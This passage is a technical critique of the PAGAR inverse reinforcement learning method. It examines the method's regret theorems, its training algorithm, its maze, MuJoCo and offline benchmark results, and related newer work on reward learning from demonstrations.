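Theorem 2 has four premises:

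- The candidate set contains an aligned reward function.
- The distance from the ranking threshold up to the best utility, under any aligned candidate, is smaller than the distance between the acceptance and ranking thresholds under any aligned candidate.
- Under each aligned candidate, L_r·W_E − δ is no larger than the distance from the ranking threshold to the best utility.
- Under each misaligned candidate, L_r·W_E − δ is smaller than the smallest distance between the two thresholds among the aligned candidates.

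Together, these keep π̂'s worst regret below that smallest distance between thresholds. A policy that fell below an aligned candidate's acceptance threshold would have a larger regret, so the minimax-regret policy cannot fall below any of those acceptance thresholds.

Theorem 3 requires that, for every candidate, L_r·W_E − δ is no larger than the smallest distance between ranking threshold and best utility among the aligned candidates. The minimax-regret policy then reaches every ranking threshold directly. The appendix version, Proposition 5, uses the largest distance instead, which would not support the conclusion. Theorem 3 also lists the second premise above, but its proof never uses it.

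In the five-policy example, with δ = −1 and a learner that can reproduce the expert exactly, W_E is 0 and the bound on regret is 1. Under r₁, the thresholds are 8 and 10 and the best utility is 11. The premises of both theorems hold, and P1 meets both standards.

Someone who does not know the task can check only one side of these inequalities. They choose δ, and could estimate L_r and W_E if they had a way to measure the distance between trajectories. W_E may be large when there are few demonstrations, because even the expert's own policy will not reproduce the recorded trajectories exactly. The thresholds and the division of the candidates into aligned and misaligned both depend on which policies are acceptable.

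### A simpler condition

Weak acceptance does not require the ranking threshold. Let r⁺ be any aligned candidate. If L_r·W_E − δ is, for every candidate r, below the lowest regret of any unacceptable policy under r⁺, then the minimax-regret policy has too little regret under r⁺ to be unacceptable. Zhou and Li do not state the result this way, but it follows from their inequality and replaces the last three premises with one.

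It also clarifies the role of δ. Suppose the learner can reproduce an acceptable expert exactly, and δ = J_IRL(r⁺). The expert then has a regret of at most −δ under every candidate, and so does the minimax-regret policy. Since −δ is the expert's regret under r⁺, the minimax-regret policy does at least as well as the expert under r⁺ and must be acceptable. The guarantee also holds for lower δ, as long as −δ is less than the regret of the best unacceptable policy under r⁺. In the five-policy example, this covers every δ from −1 down to just above −6.

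A suitable δ therefore exists if the expert is acceptable, the learner can reproduce the expert, and an aligned reward function is available, but finding that δ still requires knowledge of the task.

### Pass-or-fail tasks

Zhou and Li argue that their premises are easier to meet in tasks with a binary outcome, such as reaching a target while avoiding obstacles. Aligned and misaligned reward functions should differ more sharply in these tasks than in tasks where performance is a matter of degree. They also think it reasonable to assume that the expert has low regret across the candidate set.

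A theorem by Dennis and colleagues supports the intuition. Suppose every success earns a reward in one range, every failure earns a reward in a lower range, and the gap between the ranges is wider than either range. Suppose also that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is at most the width of a range, while a policy that fails where success was possible has a regret of at least the gap. Minimizing the maximum regret therefore yields a policy that succeeds wherever possible. The 2023 preprint used a similar condition.

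The NeurIPS version of the theorem fits pass-or-fail tasks badly. If all successes are equally good, the ranking threshold equals the best utility, and the third premise requires L_r·W_E − δ to be at most 0. If the learner can reproduce the expert, that means δ = 0, which again assumes an optimal expert. If the successes are unranked, the two thresholds are equal and the second premise requires a distance smaller than zero. The simpler condition has neither problem, so the intuition about these tasks can still be right even though Theorem 2 doesn't capture it.

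Even when a single attempt clearly passes or fails, a policy has only a probability of passing. If the standard is a 90% pass rate, a policy that passes 89.9% of the time is unacceptable but may have almost the same utility as an acceptable one. In that case, the gap between the standard and the best attainable performance protects the learner.

### When ordinary IRL already works

PAGAR should not make things worse when the best-fitting reward function is fine. Propositions 7 and 8 address this, assuming that IRL reaches a Nash equilibrium, which is a reward function r\* and policy π\* such that neither the reward learner nor the policy learner can gain by changing its choice alone.

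According to Proposition 7, the maximum-margin version of PAGAR gives the same solution as IRL at δ = δ\*, where only the best-fitting reward functions remain. The equilibrium policy is optimal under all of these reward functions, so its regret is zero.

An early example from Zhou and Li shows that the equilibrium assumption matters. It uses the same two-state, five-step environment as before, but the expert now leaves s₀ for s₁ at once. One reward function gives 4 per step in either state, and another gives 5 per step in s₁ and nothing in s₀. The expert gets a total reward of 20 under both, and no policy gets more, so both functions fit the expert's behaviour perfectly. A learner that trains only on the constant reward might never leave s₀. Leaving at once is the only policy with zero regret under both functions, so minimax regret correctly selects it.

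Proposition 8 covers lower values of δ. If r\* is aligned, the minimax-regret policy is acceptable as long as δ\* − δ is no more than the distance between r\*'s ranking threshold and its best utility. At equilibrium π\* has regret of at most δ\* − δ under every candidate, so the minimax-regret policy does too, including under r\*. The same proof works with the lower acceptance threshold, which allows a larger δ\* − δ. This is useful reassurance about moderate values of δ, but it applies only where IRL had already found an aligned reward function.

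Zhou and Li also compare the two methods through Proposition 2, which rewrites minimax regret as maximising a combination of utilities. For each policy, the combination puts some weight on the reward function with the largest regret and the rest on a baseline distribution over the candidates. They describe this as a mixture whose weights adjust to the policy. The weights add up to 1, but their choice of baseline makes one of them zero or negative, so the combination is hard to read as a mixture in the ordinary sense.

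### Sensitivity to scale

Like the IRL margin, regret depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling a reward function doubles every regret under it, which gives that function more influence over the result.

This is enough to make the policy fail in the worked example. If the reward for each step in s₂ is 2 instead of 1, minimax regret over the whole family gives x = 0.77, and the agent reaches s₆ only 42% of the time. If the reward is ½, x falls to 0.45 and the agent visits s₂ too rarely. The policy passes with the original rewards because the two features happen to be on suitable scales.

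Including every possible rescaling does not solve the problem. Suppose δ is negative and the learner can reproduce the expert. Any reward function under which the expert is suboptimal can then be scaled until the expert's regret is −δ, and the minimax-regret policy has regret of at most −δ under that scaled function. So the policy must do at least as well as the expert under every reward function, whatever the value of δ, which is the same guarantee Syed and Schapire gave. PAGAR is a distinct method only if something limits the size of the rewards.

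### When one regret hides the others

A regret-seeking adversary concentrates on a few cases, which can be very useful. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies agents that learn a proxy goal because it usually coincides with the true one during training. In most of its experiments, adversaries selected levels that distinguish the two goals far more often than those levels occurred naturally. In a game called Cheese in the Corner, agents trained with each of the regret-based methods learned the true goal when only 1% of levels distinguished it from the proxy. At some proportions of distinguishing levels, agents trained on randomly selected levels learned the wrong goal while those trained with regret-based methods still learned the true one. However, these adversaries measured regret with the true reward, which PAGAR does not have. The result supports using regret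 to find rare, informative cases, but not to identify the right reward function.

Concentration can also stop learning too early. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out that once an agent's regret is within the minimax bound on every level, the adversary offers only levels where regret can't be reduced further. The agent then stops improving, even though it may still have a lot to learn on other levels.

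A minimax-regret policy can ignore the task even when the candidate set contains an aligned reward function. Suppose one candidate gives 10 for using the left door, another gives 10 for using the right door, and an aligned one gives 4 for switching off an alarm. If the expert uses each door half the time and always switches off the alarm, all three are in the candidate set at δ = −5. Every policy has a worst-case regret of at least 5, because using one door means not using the other. Ignoring the alarm gives a regret of only 4 under the aligned reward, so a minimax-regret policy can ignore it. Raising δ above −5 would remove both door rewards, but the learner would have to know to do that.

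Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective that selects among the minimax-regret policies, and their algorithm, ReMiDi, keeps learning where training with the standard adversary stalls. PAGAR's objective does not make this further selection, but a similar rule for rewards could minimise the remaining regrets once the largest can go no lower. In this example, that rule would switch off the alarm.

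## The algorithm and what the experiments show

Computing the minimax-regret policy exactly would require finding the best policy for every candidate reward function. Zhou and Li approximate it with Algorithm 1, which trains three neural networks together: the protagonist π_P, the antagonist π_A and a single reward function r. Each iteration changes all three slightly.

### One iteration

The algorithm first runs both policies in the environment and records their trajectories. It then updates the antagonist by ordinary reinforcement learning on its own trajectories, to raise its utility under r plus an entropy bonus.

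The protagonist comes next, although the printed pseudocode names the antagonist again by mistake. The best attainable utility under r does not depend on the protagonist, so for a fixed r, reducing regret just means raising utility. The protagonist therefore trains on r in the same way as the antagonist, but it also learns from the antagonist's trajectories. Let ξ = π_P(a|s) / π_A(a|s), the protagonist's probability of an action divided by the antagonist's. Let A be the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the antagonist does on average in that state. The extra objective is the average, over the antagonist's samples, of

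min( ξ·A, clip(ξ, 0.8, 1.2)·A )

where clip keeps ξ between 0.8 and 1.2. The formula comes from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses it to compare a policy with its own previous version. If an action is better than average for the antagonist, the protagonist gains by choosing it more often, until it is 1.2 times as likely to choose it as the antagonist is. For an action that is worse than average, the incentive to avoid it ends at 0.8 times.

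Zhou and Li justify this objective with an upper bound on U_r(π_P) − U_r(π_A), but raising an upper bound does not guarantee that the difference rises. The argument needs a lower bound, which is what the theorem they adapt from work on trust region policy optimisation provides.

The last update changes the reward function, to minimise

J_PAGAR(r) + λ·(δ − J_IRL(r))

J_PAGAR estimates U_r(π_P) − U_r(π_A), the negative of the protagonist's regret, so reducing it raises the regret. The second term is a penalty that grows as r moves further outside the candidate set. It is weighted by λ, which starts at 1,000. In the maze experiments, the algorithm multiplies λ by exp(δ − J_IRL(r)) after every iteration, so λ rises while r is outside the set and falls once r is inside.

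The antagonist also supplies the trajectories for the "best policy" term in J_IRL. Without the protagonist and J_PAGAR, the algorithm is ordinary IRL with the antagonist as its learner.

Both policies train on the same reward function, so the protagonist can become a compromise between several reward functions only by retaining some of what it learned under earlier ones. In the worked example with states s₂ and s₆, a protagonist that adapted fully to each new reward function would jump between x = 0 and x = 1 and never settle at x = 0.624. Small updates and the entropy bonus counteract this jumping. Zhou and Li prove that worst-case regret is a convex function of the policy, but they don't prove that Algorithm 1 converges to the minimum of that function.

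### Estimating the regret

The obvious way to estimate regret is to add up the rewards along each policy's trajectories and subtract one average from the other. Zhou and Li found that this can have a high variance. Both totals are noisy, and the noise remains even when the policies are nearly identical and the true difference is tiny. They use two approximations instead:

J₁ = average over antagonist trajectories of Σ γᵗ·(ξ − 1)·r, plus C₁·max|r|

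J₂ = average over protagonist trajectories of Σ γᵗ·(1 − 1/ξ)·r, plus C₂·max|r|

J_PAGAR is their sum. Steps where both policies give the action the same probability have ξ = 1 and drop out of the sum, which removes much of the noise. If the antagonist chooses an action 60% of the time and the protagonist 30%, then ξ = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and the two weights are −0.5 and −1. Raising the reward for that action lowers J_PAGAR, so the search moves towards reward functions that favour actions the antagonist chooses more often than the protagonist.

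The approximations rest on Theorem 4, which uses the antagonist's advantage A where J₁ and J₂ have r. Let α be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, and ε the largest absolute advantage. With states from the protagonist's trajectories, the error in the estimated utility difference is at most

2αγε / (1 − γ)²

When the states come from the antagonist's trajectories, the limit is larger by a factor of 2α + 1. These limits are very loose. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the first is 198ε, while any two utilities can differ by at most 200ε if all rewards lie between −ε and ε. The constants C₁ and C₂ stand in for these error terms, and Zhou and Li set them heuristically from an estimate of how far apart the policies are.

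Theorem 4 assumes that the antagonist is optimal under r. Its proof doesn't need this assumption, but the assumption matters in the next step, where Zhou and Li replace the advantage A with the reward r. Even an optimal antagonist doesn't justify this replacement. Suppose that turning left leads to a state with a reward of 1, turning right leads to a state with a reward of 0, and the turn itself earns nothing. If the antagonist goes left and the protagonist goes right, the protagonist's regret is γ. But the averages in J₁ and J₂ are both 0, because the two turns earn the same immediate reward and neither policy has a choice afterwards. The advantage would have included the later reward.

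There is a case where the substitution is exact. When PAGAR builds on GAIL, it computes the reward as

r = log π_A + log((1 − D)/D)

where D is now the estimated probability that the learner, not the expert, produced the action. If D is ½ everywhere, r equals log π_A, which is the antagonist's advantage once the entropy bonus counts towards utility. This is where adversarial IRL ends up when it succeeds and the discriminator can no longer tell the antagonist from the expert. PAGAR deliberately moves the reward function away from that point to look for regret, so it relies on the approximation where it is least secure.

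The appendix adds two losses that do not require an optimal antagonist. Both use exp(r) as the optimal policy's action probabilities, which is correct only if exp(r) sums to 1 over the actions in every state.

### The maze tasks

The most favourable results come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. In SimpleCrossing it has to find the gap in a wall and go through it. The layout changes every episode, and the agent sees only a small area in front of it. Zhou and Li score the finished policies with the built-in reward, which is zero unless the agent reaches the goal.

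The experiments compare PAGAR with three methods: GAIL, VAIL, and IQ-Learn. VAIL adds to GAIL a limit on how much information the discriminator can extract from each state and action. PAGAR can build on either of these, giving PAGAR-GAIL and PAGAR-VAIL. It cannot build on IQ-Learn, because IQ-Learn learns the value of each action directly and never produces an explicit reward function.

The PAGAR versions reach high returns with relatively little experience when given ten demonstrations, whose returns average 0.92 in DoorKey and 0.93 in SimpleCrossing. Zhou and Li also compare PAGAR-VAIL with plain VAIL using one demonstration, and PAGAR-VAIL again learns a good policy with considerably less experience. They report these results as learning curves, without a table of final returns or success rates, so it is clearer which method learned faster than how often each final policy solves the maze.

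A second experiment bears more directly on task alignment. Zhou and Li use ten demonstrations from SimpleCrossing with one wall to train policies in versions with two and three walls, and in FourRooms, a maze of four rooms connected by gaps. PAGAR outperforms GAIL, VAIL and IQ-Learn in these mazes. The agent trains in the new maze, and only the demonstrations come from the old one. Zhou and Li call this setting zero-shot, though the term usually means that the agent gets no training in the new environment.

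The baselines may struggle because the discriminator can identify the learner by its surroundings. Views with two dividing walls never occur in the demonstrations, so a discriminator can detect them without learning anything about reaching the goal. A learner trained on the discriminator's output would then be rewarded for avoiding unfamiliar views. PAGAR is meant to prevent this kind of failure, and the transfer results are the best evidence that it helps.

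Zhou and Li also vary the form of the discriminator. In one version, its outputs for different actions are independent, and in the other they must sum to 1 across the actions in a state. In DoorKey, PAGAR-GAIL needs fewer samples than GAIL with either form. This makes it less likely that the advantage depends on one particular choice of network, but it does not test the effect of the candidate set's size.

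### The threshold in the maze runs

The mazes are also where PAGAR uses a threshold below its maximum. The appendix treats J_IRL as a loss with δ as its upper limit. Reversing the signs so that higher values remain better gives thresholds of −1.2 for PAGAR-GAIL and −0.8 for PAGAR-VAIL.

The meaning of these numbers depends on how the code computes the discriminator's loss. They can't refer to the GAIL formula exactly as printed, because its value is never positive and would always satisfy an upper limit of 1.2. The usual cross-entropy loss is positive. If the code adds its two terms, the negated loss is −2·ln 2, or about −1.39, for a discriminator that guesses and 0 for a perfect one. A threshold of −1.2 on the negated loss then corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 55%, and −0.8 to about 67%. These would be fairly loose requirements, which fits the aim of keeping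 many reward functions.

If the antagonist came to imitate the expert perfectly, no discriminator could do better than guessing or meet either threshold. λ would keep rising, and the regret term would gradually lose influence. If the code averages the two terms of the discriminator's objective instead of adding them, guessing scores about −0.69 and satisfies both thresholds, so the demonstrations barely constrain the reward function.

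Zhou and Li do not explain how they chose the two values, and they compare several values of δ only in the worked example with states s₂ and s₆, not in any benchmark. The maze results therefore show that the whole algorithm can beat its baselines, but not how much of the gain comes from the larger candidate set.

### Continuous control

The other benchmarks use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to move simple bodies such as a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant". Their scores measure how well the agent moves, so they have no natural threshold between success and failure.

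Zhou and Li combine PAGAR with f-IRL, which infers a reward function by matching how often the expert visits each state, and compare it with plain f-IRL in four environments. Both methods reach similar final returns, but PAGAR needs fewer iterations, with the largest reductions on Ant and Walker2d. They find the same pattern when comparing PAGAR with GAIL and VAIL on Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Hopper, InvertedPendulum and Swimmer. On HalfCheetah, PAGAR matches both baselines in half as many iterations.

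Comparing the methods by iteration probably makes PAGAR look more sample-efficient than it is. GAIL and VAIL run one policy for 2,048 steps between updates, while PAGAR has to run two policies. If each of PAGAR's policies also runs for 2,048 steps, each PAGAR iteration uses twice as much experience. The f-IRL curves use environment steps instead, which is a fairer measure as long as the count includes both policies.

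IQ-Learn does badly on Walker2d but beats PAGAR and the other baselines "by a large margin" on another task. The paper omits the task's name there, but the context suggests HalfCheetah. IQ-Learn also updates its policy at every step, 2,048 times as often as the iteration axis suggests, so the curves don't reliably show how much computation each method needs.

The control runs hardly test PAGAR's main idea. For GAIL and VAIL, Zhou and Li list δ as its maximum, δ*, in every control task except VAIL on HalfCheetah. In theory, this leaves only the best-fitting reward functions. In these runs λ is also fixed at 1,000, so λ·δ* is a constant and doesn't affect the search. The reward function is therefore trained to minimise J_PAGAR − 1,000·J_IRL, which is ordinary IRL with a small regret term added.

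Faster learning could come from the J_PAGAR term or from the second policy, whose trajectories give the protagonist more to learn from. Training both policies on the plain IRL reward without J_PAGAR would help show which, but Zhou and Li do not report that experiment.

The setting of δ also makes it harder to assess the paper's claim that pass-or-fail tasks suit PAGAR better. PAGAR's advantage was clearer in the mazes than in continuous control, but the maze runs also used lower thresholds, fewer demonstrations than some of the control tasks, and environments that the agent could only partly see. Any of these could explain the difference.

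### Offline results

In offline learning the agent cannot explore and has to learn from a fixed dataset. Zhou and Li use expert trajectories from D4RL, a standard collection of such datasets, together with trajectories from a random policy. The baseline, RECOIL, learns value functions without an explicit reward function. The scores are averages over four runs:

| Dataset | RECOIL | PAGAR-RECOIL | Difference |
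|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 106.87 ± 2.69 | 111.16 ± 0.51 | 4.29 |
| halfcheetah-random | 80.84 ± 17.62 | 92.94 ± 0.10 | 12.10 |
| walker2d-random | 108.40 ± 0.04 | 108.40 ± 0.12 | 0 |
| ant-random | 113.34 ± 2.78 | 121 ± 5.86 | 7.66 |

The largest gain, on halfcheetah, is also the least certain. One bad run in four could produce RECOIL's spread there. For example, three scores near 90 and one near 54 have almost exactly the reported average and spread. PAGAR may have made training more reliable on this task, but four runs are too few to tell. If the spreads are standard deviations, a Welch t-test gives p-values of about 0.05 for hopper, 0.07 for ant and 0.26 for halfcheetah.

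It is also doubtful that the table measures the effect of minimax regret. This version has no threshold δ, and Zhou and Li describe its regret loss as a heuristic:

J_PAGAR = E_expert[ r·max(0, ξ) ] + E_dataset[ r·min(0, ξ) ]

Since ξ is a ratio of two probabilities, it is never negative, so min(0, ξ) is always 0 and the second term vanishes. The rest of the formula lowers the reward for the expert's actions, most strongly where the protagonist is more likely than the antagonist to choose them. Perhaps the formula was meant to contain ξ − 1, as J₁ does, which would make both terms active.

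In either case, the regret loss has a weight of only 0.001 in training. PAGAR-RECOIL also differs from RECOIL in learning an explicit reward function and training two policies. Without a run that keeps those changes but sets the weight to zero, the experiments cannot show whether the regret loss caused the gains.

### Replication and newer methods

Running the public code could answer some of these questions. It includes the GAIL and VAIL versions of PAGAR, the maze tasks and the five MuJoCo tasks used with them. Its instructions list no option for f-IRL or RECOIL, so they offer no direct way to reproduce the offline table. The code depends on PyTorch 0.4.1, a version from 2018, but a ready-made software image makes setup easier. The computing requirements are modest, since Zhou and Li ran everything on a desktop processor and a GeForce GTX 1050 Ti, a budget graphics card.

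No one appears to have independently replicated the results or directly compared PAGAR with the imitation methods of 2025 and 2026. Some of the newer work still helps in judging what PAGAR adds.

*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, 2025) addresses the instability of IRL training. Its method aims to make the demonstrations more likely with every change to the reward function, which is equivalent to narrowing the gap in return between the expert and the policy that the reward function produces. This could make IRL more dependable, but it is a more thorough form of data alignment, while PAGAR is designed to accept reward functions that fit the demonstrations less well. Comparing the two on the transfer mazes would be especially informative, because a more stable baseline might remove part of PAGAR's advantage.

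A much simpler approach is to reward the learner for being close to the expert. In *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, Dong, Omori and Ross (2025) compare several ways of doing this on 32 benchmarks. Their simplest rule bases the reward on the distance to the nearest state anywhere in the demonstration. A second compares each of the learner's steps only with the part of the demonstration that is the same fraction of the way through. They test both against optimal transport methods, which match whole trajectories at the lowest total distance.

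In offline learning, the simple rules often do as well as the complicated ones. On a hopper dataset of mixed quality, the nearest-state rule scores 86.96, against 65.59 for standard optimal transport and 94.66 for training on the true reward. The nearest-state rule is less reliable on another hopper dataset, scoring 82.67 with a spread of 37.7, against 105.45 for optimal transport. The differences between rules mostly shrink with a stronger, well-tuned reinforcement learning algorithm. Dong and colleagues use different datasets from Zhou and Li, so the scores are not comparable, but they are a reason to test PAGAR's offline gains against simple, well-tuned baselines before crediting them to a more elaborate reward search.

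In online learning, by contrast, the agents make little or no progress without some constraint on timing. The nearest-state rule has a loophole, since an agent that waits at the first state of the demonstration has a distance of zero and receives the highest possible reward indefinitely. The demonstration also earns the highest possible reward at every step, so this reward function fits it perfectly. Dong and colleagues fix the problem by assuming that the learner should move at about the expert's pace, which is knowledge about the task. PAGAR is meant to avoid the need for such knowledge by training against many reward functions, but nobody seems to have tested whether it would close this loophole.
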